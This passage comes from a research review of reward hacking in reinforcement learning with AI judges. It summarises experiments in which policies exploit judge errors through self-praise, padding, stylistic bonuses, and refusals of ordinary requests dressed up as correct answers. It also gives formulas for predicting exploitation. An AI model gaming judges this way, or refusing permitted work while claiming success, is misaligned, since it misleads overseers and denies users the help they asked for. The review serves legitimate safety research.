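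Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that whether an edit should affect the verdict depends on the grading criterion. They also point out that a judge can pass every test of this kind by never changing its verdict. They therefore tested seven judges with both harmless edits and edits that made a scientific claim go beyond its evidence. At settings where the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that overstated the claim.

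The judges were about 12 percentage points better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases than when it had been made more certain, for example by removing a hedge. Removing a hedge changes the content, so the judges were failing to notice a worse answer rather than showing a bias towards its presentation. But this suggests that a policy could often sound more certain than its evidence allows without getting a lower score.

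## Training experiments checked by stronger judges

Several experiments test whether models learn to exploit a judge's errors. One judge supplies the reward, and a stronger judge or panel, kept out of training, periodically scores the same model's answers. If only the training judge's score rises, researchers interpret the gap as reward hacking. All of this is indirect evidence that models can sway judges without changing substance, because the content of the answers could also change during training.

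### What the gap between two judges measures

Researchers use two judges mainly because of cost. GRPO needs a score for every answer the policy samples, so developers tend to choose a cheap judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt and had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, score them all against rubrics. Every 20 training steps, their reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

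On medical questions, the reference score and GPT-4o mini's score both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak, although hiding random rubric criteria reduced the decline.

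Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this pattern, because it would shift that judge's whole curve by a constant. That is true of a judge that adds the same number of points to every answer. It isn't true of a judge that gives a bonus or a penalty for some style, because its average error changes as the policy uses the style more or less often. If both judges score on the same scale and the noise averages out, the quality of the answers cancels:

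> training score − reference score = training judge's average bias − reference judge's average bias

A widening gap therefore shows that the two judges' errors have diverged, but not which judge's error has changed. Suppose a policy's answers get longer without any change in content. A reference judge that penalizes extra text, as the 2026 judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues did, would give lower scores even though the answers were no less correct. If both judges instead raised their scores equally for the added length, the gap would not change, and the experimenters would mistake the higher scores for an improvement.

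Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a reference judge whose errors change with the policy could also produce a divergence. They therefore looked at the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like late in training. This suggests that presentation contributed to the divergence, but they didn't measure how much.

### Training judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, uses a single reference judge to compare many training judges. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores.

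Some of these judges learned to output a score directly. Others learned to reason before scoring, by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's, but this stage mostly taught them to stop producing malformed output.

The experiments used the judges to train three policies: Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Qwen2.5 7B (2024) and Qwen3 4B (2025). Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt, no KL penalty and up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. An answer that slightly raised the probability of a 9 earned more reward even if 8 remained the most likely score, so the policies could learn from very small biases.

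With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them. Their reference scores rose for a while and then fell badly. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy with KL penalties at four weights, but the reference score still collapsed, in line with the earlier results of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

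The reference scores kept rising with reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters. They rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The table compares several of the judges. Agreement is measured on held-out answers, and 100 would mean that the judge always gave the same score as the reference judge.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score during policy training |
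|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the reference judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, very short reasoning | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the long-reasoning judges on average |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
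| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted the results of training with it, as the theory of Lamparth and colleagues would suggest. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less often than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, and far less often than the version with rubrics. Yet only training with the reasoning judge produced policies that the reference judge kept scoring higher.

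Liu and colleagues found that after 1,100 training steps against the 4B reasoning judge, the Llama policy refused ordinary requests and presented the refusals as correct and well-judged answers. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. From the scores alone, they would have reported that reasoning judges solve the problem. The judge's instructions already warned against answers written to manipulate the score, and the reference judge still missed the manipulation when they tried several stronger versions of the warning.

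The trick also worked on a judge that had no connection with the training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Nvidia's much larger 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 36.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical, the policy scored only 39.1%.

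A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, compared with 92.4% and 86.8% for OpenAI's o3. The Llama policy had also learned to write text aimed at the judge instead of the user. The other two starting models did not reach comparable scores on the benchmark, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the judge.

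Arena-Hard's standard scores include a statistical correction for style features such as length and layout. Without it, the pairwise policy would have scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so the correction lowered its scores by about a tenth. The correction raised the other policy's creative-writing score from 85.6% to 89.6%. Correcting for a few known biases evidently does little against a policy that exploits a different one.

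These results mix changes in content with changes in presentation. The answers clearly got worse, since a refusal to write an essay has almost none of the content the user wanted. But the policy also praised its own answer, which is a change in presentation and may explain much of the score. The experiment does not separate the two effects. Comparing scores for the same refusals with and without the self-praise would show how much the judges were responding to presentation.

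The reference judge was also less independent than the design suggests, because the reasoning judges had learned by copying its reasoning. A weakness in that reasoning could pass to the copies, so a policy that learned to exploit a copy could also exploit the original. Policies trained against a judge that learned to reason without copying earned high scores only from that judge, which supports this explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation, since answers from the policies trained against the copies also misled GPT-4.1.

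### Rubric training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to depend less on any single one. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, on medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each prompt. In each field, they did one training run with GPT-4o mini as a weak judge (or "verifier") and another with gpt-oss-120b as a strong one, keeping all other settings the same.

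Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on about 92% in both fields.

To follow what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues graded its answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They looked at criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel judges reject, weighted by the points each criterion carries:

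> exploitation rate = newly credited points that the whole panel rejects ÷ all newly credited points

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. The panel unanimously rejects the first, disagrees about the second and accepts the third. The exploitation rate is 5 out of 10 points, or 50%. Disputed criteria don't count as exploitation, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

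| Training judge and field | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

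Results were no better for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In medicine, the rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise even when a policy is not getting better at exploiting its judge, because real improvement tends to slow down during training. For example, if the judge newly credits 100 points at an early check, 39 of them wrongly, the rate is 39%. If the policy later earns only 21 new points legitimately and the judge still grants 39 wrongly, the rate is 39 out of 60, or 65%. This matches the rise in medicine without any increase in false credits. The rising rate does show that false credits made up a growing share of the apparent progress.

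The panel's own scores are a better measure of the damage. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 on the panel's score by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. There, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and ended at 0.277. It lost about a fifth of its gain, based on the published scores, though the paper puts the loss at a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316, almost level with its peak.

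By these measures, training against the weak judge helped at first and did mild harm later. The 22-point fall that Yang and colleagues saw in science was far worse, even though they also trained against GPT-4o mini with rubrics from the same collection. They used different policies, training settings and test questions, and the severity of reward hacking seems to depend a lot on such details.

### What the judges got wrong

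Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify all 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave full credit for some of them. An answer might list the side effects of a drug but not explain which ones need urgent care, although the criterion asks for both.
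- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated, such as a reason that a reader could guess.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim that the criterion required.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. So the policies appear to have earned more and more credit from ordinary mistakes that better judges also make, though less often, rather than from one unusual loophole in GPT-4o mini.

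In each group, the judge gives credit for content that is missing from the answer, whereas with a bonus for tone or layout, the content is all there and the judge overrates it. The two may be connected, since a fluent, well-organised answer probably makes a missing element easier to overlook, but the classification can't show whether this happened. Answers grew to as much as four times their original length, so much of the content must have changed as well.

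### Why judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel models compared its answers with those of the starting model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

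In the ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating dropped by about one point.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that this happens because rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the points were for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% were for being correct or for leaving out something unwanted. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead.

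During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success rate on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more incorrect claims because they made more claims overall, and the proportion that were incorrect was not noticeably higher. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training a policy on a more balanced rubric.

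The comparison without a rubric was not neutral about length either. Judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to rate conciseness before giving an overall rating. This is sensible for judging medical answers, but it favours the starting model, which gave shorter answers. The result was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where training made answers only 1.7 times longer. There the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the judges without a rubric chose the starting model in about 57% of decided cases.

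Training with a stronger judge reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall ratings that GPT-5.4 gave, again without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points after training with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Part of the problem that seemed to come from rubrics may therefore come from the judges applying them.

### When the reference judge makes the same mistake

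The Llama policy's success against gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 shows that a rising reference score doesn't prove answers have improved. For questions with an answer key, the key can show how often scores rise without the answers improving. Zhou (*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, 2026) had Qwen3 models answer school mathematics questions and judge their own answers. Training then favoured the answers the model had accepted. Zhou limited the models' written reasoning to keep their accuracy low, and checked the results against a hidden key.

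The share of answers that the four-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the answers to judges that were not used in the training. Gemma 3 12B, which is from a different family, accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% after it. Qwen3 14B accepted 57% before and 77% after.

Zhou's figures also imply that a developer without the answer key would have seen the acceptance rate for all answers rise from about 81% to 93% with Gemma as the reference judge, and from about 65% to 80% with Qwen3 14B. Either rise would have looked like solid evidence of progress that had not happened. With a panel of three model families that accepts an answer only if all three do, the rate would have risen from about 50% to 57%. After training, this panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average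 of 65% across three runs.

This evidence is also indirect, because the policy changed its mistakes as well as the wording around them. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, and they were cleanly structured but contained faulty arithmetic.

Wang, who also used an answer key, tried 12 pairings of small policies and judges, and accuracy never improved by more than 0.04. In a control run, even rewarding correct answers directly brought no detectable gain for the smaller of the two policies, so its judges alone can't explain its flat accuracy. Within a model family, larger judges were fooled less.

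A panel offers less protection than its size suggests if its members make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge picked the better of two answers 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. All three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The following formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

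> effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

For these three judges, the effective number is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. It measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, so one or two judges wouldn't necessarily be as accurate as the panel. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, because those pairs shared about as many errors as pairs of Gemini models. Adding five smaller open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes.

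Hossain and colleagues used ordinary answers that no one had optimized against a judge. Training could make the overlap in judges' errors matter more, since a policy that is repeatedly rewarded for an error will repeat it, and any reference judge with the same weakness will keep approving it. The risk is probably greater when the reference judge comes from the same model family as the training judge. For example, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the only outside grader for policies trained against either a small Qwen model or the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

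Learned gains can also carry over between unrelated judges. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed this with models from before 2025 in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*. Training on one judge's scores raised frozen models' ratings by 0.16 to 0.64 points on a 10-point scale, and the effect persisted under a judge not used in training.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion-level labels per field, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1. The strong judge was therefore about as close to the experts as the panel used to check it, so some of the 15 to 28% of new credits that count as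 exploitation under the strong judge may be mistakes by the panel.

The experts labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the policies in the experiment. Their labels show that the panel grades ordinary answers reasonably well, but not how it would grade answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge.

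## Training experiments with judge errors known in advance

Experimenters can plant an error in a judge, or measure the judge's existing errors, before training begins. They then know which errors the policy could exploit and can count the training steps until it does. Comparing two judges is less informative, because a gap between their scores doesn't show which judge is wrong. Experiments with known errors give the clearest measure of how easily policies learn to exploit a judge, but the evidence is still indirect for policies that sway a judge without changing the substance of their answers.

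### A bonus planted in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward from two judges, both running the model Qwen3.5-27B. One scores each answer against a rubric, from 0 to 1. The other only checks whether the answer has one chosen feature, and adds a bonus if it does:

> reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

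This setup uses the theory's split into quality and bias, with the bias known exactly. The four features were particular words, warm closing phrases, a fixed three-part structure, and praise of the answer itself. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to follow detailed instructions and to answer medical questions. Each run paired one feature with one of these two tasks, making eight settings.

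The gap between the reward and the clean score depends only on how many answers have the feature. An average gap of 0.1 means that 20% of answers receive the bonus. Wang and colleagues say hacking starts at the first step where this gap is large and the feature is common among the top-scoring answers. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations of cut-offs, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share of top-scoring answers with the feature, and chose the step that came up most often. The table gives the earliest and latest steps in brackets.

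The odds ratio is explained below. The last column compares each policy's score with that of a policy trained without the bonus, using either HealthBench, a medical benchmark, or IFBench, a test of instruction following. Both benchmarks are scored out of 100.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step | Odds ratio | Loss on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 4.2 points |
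| Medical | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 3.0 points |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 6.0 points |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 6.0 points |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 11.3 points |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 9.6 points |
| Instructions | Warm closing phrases | No hacking | – | – |
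| Medical | Three-part structure | No hacking | – | – |

The policy learned to collect the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never did in the other two. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely used these features on those tasks and would have needed much longer to discover them, but they did not extend the runs to check.

The exact steps are uncertain because each comes from a single run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that the onset varies a lot even when only the random seed changes. Predicting the median onset of five runs from the median of five others with the same settings gave an average error of about 24%. Chance could easily explain the difference between steps 68 and 91, but probably not the difference between 68 and 478.

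The bonus was also very large, at half the range of the clean score. By comparison, the biases that Popov found with filenames moved a judge's average mark by 0.09 to 0.20 points out of 10. When Wang and colleagues raised the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0, the onset moved modestly, from step 133 to step 70 for particular words in medical answers and from step 316 to step 262 for the three-part structure. This is probably partly because GRPO rescales the scores. But even the smallest bonus they tried was far larger than most natural biases, so the experiment can't show how long a policy would take to find a natural bias.

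### Features that accompany good answers

Wang and colleagues explain the different onsets by how often each feature accompanies success on the task. They looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. They measured the association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of seeing the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of seeing it in an unsuccessful one. For example, if 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 10/90 (0.11) and 17/83 (0.20), and the ratio is about 0.54. The table's values for self-praise are close to this, so the policy's successful answers were less likely to contain it than its unsuccessful ones.

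Features with low odds ratios took longer to become common. This fits the hitchhiking mechanism of Soubki and colleagues, because when a feature spreads alongside good answers, more answers receive the bonus.

Six runs are not much evidence for this, and the paper's follow-up weakens it. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the three-part structure had a higher odds ratio than the particular words (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87) but took far longer to catch on. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the relationship holds for every size of bonus. The reversal may be due to testing the two features on different tasks, but many of the runs behind the original pattern also used different tasks.

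A larger experiment gives the idea better support. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on long decimal sums and planted errors in the program that checked the results. This setup let them measure true accuracy at every step, although the checker is not an AI judge. In about 60 runs, each with a different three-word phrase, the checker accepted any answer that contained the phrase. The untrained model already used each phrase in 5 to 15% of its answers. Before training, they measured whether those answers were correct more or less often than average.

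The more common phrases spread whether they went with correct or wrong answers. Accuracy rose for a while and then stalled when they went with correct answers, but collapsed when they went with wrong ones. The rarer phrases spread only if they went with correct answers. Those that went with wrong answers became rarer still and did little harm, because the policy found a better way to earn the reward before it could learn to use them. An association with correct answers therefore seems to matter most when the feature is rare to begin with.

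Features that are harder to produce spread more slowly once the model has started using them. In the medical runs of Wang and colleagues, the favoured words spread from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps, while the three-part structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the structure in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%. A more capable model would presumably find the structure easier to produce, and so might exploit it faster.

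### What the bonus cost

All six policies that learned to collect the bonus did worse at their task than a policy trained without it. The losses ranged from 3.0 to 11.3 points, and the policies rewarded for self-praise lost the most on both tasks. In medicine, the policies rewarded for words and for warm closings scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model's 42.8. The other four policies scored lower than the untrained model on their task.

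An outside judge's scores would not always have revealed the decline in performance. On Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, the policy rewarded for self-praise on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. But the same policy's score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, which tests constraints that can be verified. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learned habits happen to suit Arena-Hard's judge.

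Because the bonus never depended on content, it measures how much score the policy gained from presentation alone. But task scores fell, which means the content changed too, and the experiment doesn't show why. The policy may have learned less because the bonus outweighed differences in quality. Or the features may have made good answers harder to write, as three required parts easily could.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

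Real judges have many flaws at once, and a policy might find any of them. Lyu and colleagues tested whether they could predict the first one. For each kind of degenerate answer, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it, which is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Multiplying the two by the number of answers sampled per training step gives the pattern's exposure:

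> exposure = samples per step × rate of producing the pattern × false-positive rate

Suppose the policy produces a pattern in 1.5% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 samples per step, the policy earns about 2.3 undeserved rewards per step (256 × 0.015 × 0.6), which is the pattern's exposure. In the main experiment, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92, so this one is just high enough that it could be exploited.

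The policy was a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and it hardly ever produced such answers by itself, so Lyu and colleagues trained it to do so before the reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with 14 kinds of degenerate answer. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, with a different share in each of three versions of the policy. This let the researchers vary how often the policy produced each kind without changing how the judge scored it.

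They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest production rate in two.

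Exposure also predicted the timing. A pattern with twice the exposure took about half as many steps to reach onset. The policy collected between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards before onset, rather than the roughly fixed number that this relationship suggests. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to these runs predicts onset at about step 120 for the pattern in the example, with a 90% range from about 64 to 222.

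The follow-up runs are a stronger test of exposure because the predictions were made in advance. In six of them, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, in 3 to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in all six, although every policy exploited it sooner than the middle of the predicted range. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after spotting a flaw, and exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited, the policy took only 10 and 20 extra steps to exploit another.

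Exposure is a weaker predictor of what happens later. In six runs the policy eventually switched to a second pattern, and in each case the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. The first pattern spreads because it is common, but once most answers use it, a rarer pattern with a higher acceptance rate has the advantage.

Comparing patterns within a run is also easier than comparing runs. Deng and colleagues found that a policy that cheated more often at the start did not always begin to cheat habitually sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all affected when habitual cheating began. Sampling more answers per problem made it begin earlier, as we would expect from the exposure formula.

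The effect of a judge's errors on training can also depend on whether it accepts the same wrong answer to many problems, which its average false-positive rate doesn't show. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. That wrong answer was either different for every problem or shared by several or all of them. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers that the checker accepted. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share after training was about 16% on average.

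This happens because the network uses the same weights for every problem. If a wrong answer is rewarded on one problem and rejected on 63, the 63 mostly determine what the network learns. Judge biases towards presentation, such as a preference for an assured tone, are probably closer to the shared error. That extrapolation from a toy model is fragile, because runs varied widely around the 16% average, and whether wrong answers became more or less common than at the start depended on the learning rate.

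### Why hard prompts matter

The policies of Lyu and colleagues exploited their judges only on hard problems. The untrained policy tried each problem eight times. The hard set contains the problems it solved once or twice, and the easy set those it solved five to seven times. With four of the judges, Lyu and colleagues trained every policy once on each set, making 12 pairs of runs. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones.

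GRPO explains much of this. With eight answers per prompt and a judge that only accepts or rejects, the push towards an accepted answer depends on the share q of the group that the judge accepts:

> push towards an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is GRPO's usual rescaling applied to a reward of 1. Early in training, the judges with serious flaws accepted 19 to 23% of answers to the hard problems and 61 to 67% of answers to the easy ones. This gives a push of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, so a successful trick counted for about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but even then a successful trick would count for roughly twice as much on a hard problem.

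Rejected attempts also matter. On average, a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. The earlier pattern, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, will spread where the judge accepts 20% of all answers but decline where it accepts 64%, however often the policy produces it. Some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on the easy problems.

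The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on sets from a single source. But the mechanism is simple enough that the result is probably not an artifact of the data. The result is a problem for scalable oversight, because developers most need AI judges for tasks where honest success is rare.

### Runs in which nothing happened

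Of the 36 main runs by Lyu and colleagues, 24 ended without exploitation. These were all 12 runs on easy problems, nine of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns, and all three runs without planted patterns. The last three showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even though they used hard problems and the judge with the worst flaws.

The untrained policy gave degenerate answers so rarely that the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times too low, even if a judge had accepted them all. At that rate, the policy would need more than 8,000 steps of the same size to receive 234 undeserved rewards, the fewest that preceded exploitation in the main runs. Large commercial training runs sample far more answers per step and could reach that number much sooner, so 1.92 is not a safe limit for other training runs.

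Some judges also gave the policy nothing to exploit. One with half a billion parameters, built specifically to compare answers with a reference, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A much larger model released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted one pattern on 85% of problems. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%, so Lyu and colleagues saw no point in training against it.

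Egashira and colleagues also saw models fail to exploit a known flaw. One model never wrote the word that would have fooled the checker, and it trained as if the checker were perfect. In another test, making the checker accept wrong answers with the word only half the time stopped the policy from exploiting it, though the same word had ruined training when it always worked. Policies also had trouble exploiting a checker that accepted wrong answers of a certain length. In most of these runs, the checker accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout training, perhaps because hitting a narrow range of lengths is harder than adding a word.

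Naturally occurring errors can be harmless too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accept some honest but incorrect solutions. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that these errors raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems and did not grow over 800 steps. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error.

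They also warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment on an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters and found the same pattern. Lyu and colleagues used a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may well find tricks that no one has listed.

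### How much of the answer survived

Lyu and colleagues planted answers that contain no solution. Their judges couldn't have responded to a persuasive solution, because when an answer had a marked final result, the judges saw only that result and the reference, not the reasoning. Rarity would also hardly keep a model from learning a habit of tone or layout, so learning it would depend on how strongly the judge prefers it.

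Other policies kept part of the content. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why a security rule allows or blocks a request. A program could determine exactly which facts mattered. They measured the errors of several imperfect graders before training, then used each as the reward for 150 steps. One grader checked that the cited facts were enough to justify the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model trained with it learned to cite about eight facts when three were enough. Its training score reached 0.94 while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact reward instead raised the true quality to 0.87.

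The padding changed the evidence the explanations gave, so it altered their content as well as their length. The word count stayed unremarkable, so a check for long-windedness would have missed the padding. When an AI judge provided the reward instead, training went about as well as with the exact reward. This is encouraging, but the task has a small, fixed list of facts to cite and leaves little room for rhetoric.

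Of these experiments, one of the runs by Egashira and colleagues comes closest to keeping content fixed. The checker in that run accepted every answer containing a certain polite word. The policy learned to open with that word and then worked through the sum much as before, mostly correctly. The opening made the answers neither better nor worse. But once nearly every answer included the word and earned the full reward, getting the sums right no longer increased the reward.

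The smaller main model, with 1.7 billion parameters, began at about 21% accuracy and stopped at 64%. With a perfect checker, it reached 86%. With a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, it still reached 82%, because no habit it could learn would make its wrong answers more likely to be accepted.

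## Training experiments that reward persuasion

Some researchers train models to persuade an AI judge. The reward is the change in the judge's stated belief, or the judge's preference for one argument over another. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) computes a reward of this kind after every turn of a conversation, using the judge's internal probabilities. Higher scores are expected, since the training rewards them, but they don't show whether the model presented the same case better, reasoned better, or changed the facts. Because the models were free to change the content of their arguments, these experiments give only indirect evidence about whether models can learn to sway judges without changing the substance.

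### Prosecutors with a fixed list of evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each of their 1,221 cases has a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented facts easier to identify than in an open debate. The policy plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays a juror who sees only the background of the case and the prosecutor's arguments. After each of three rounds, the juror gives a probability of guilt. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is simple:

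> reward = final probability of guilt − initial probability of guilt

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters for 100 GRPO steps on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100. A sceptical juror started at a probability of 0.1.

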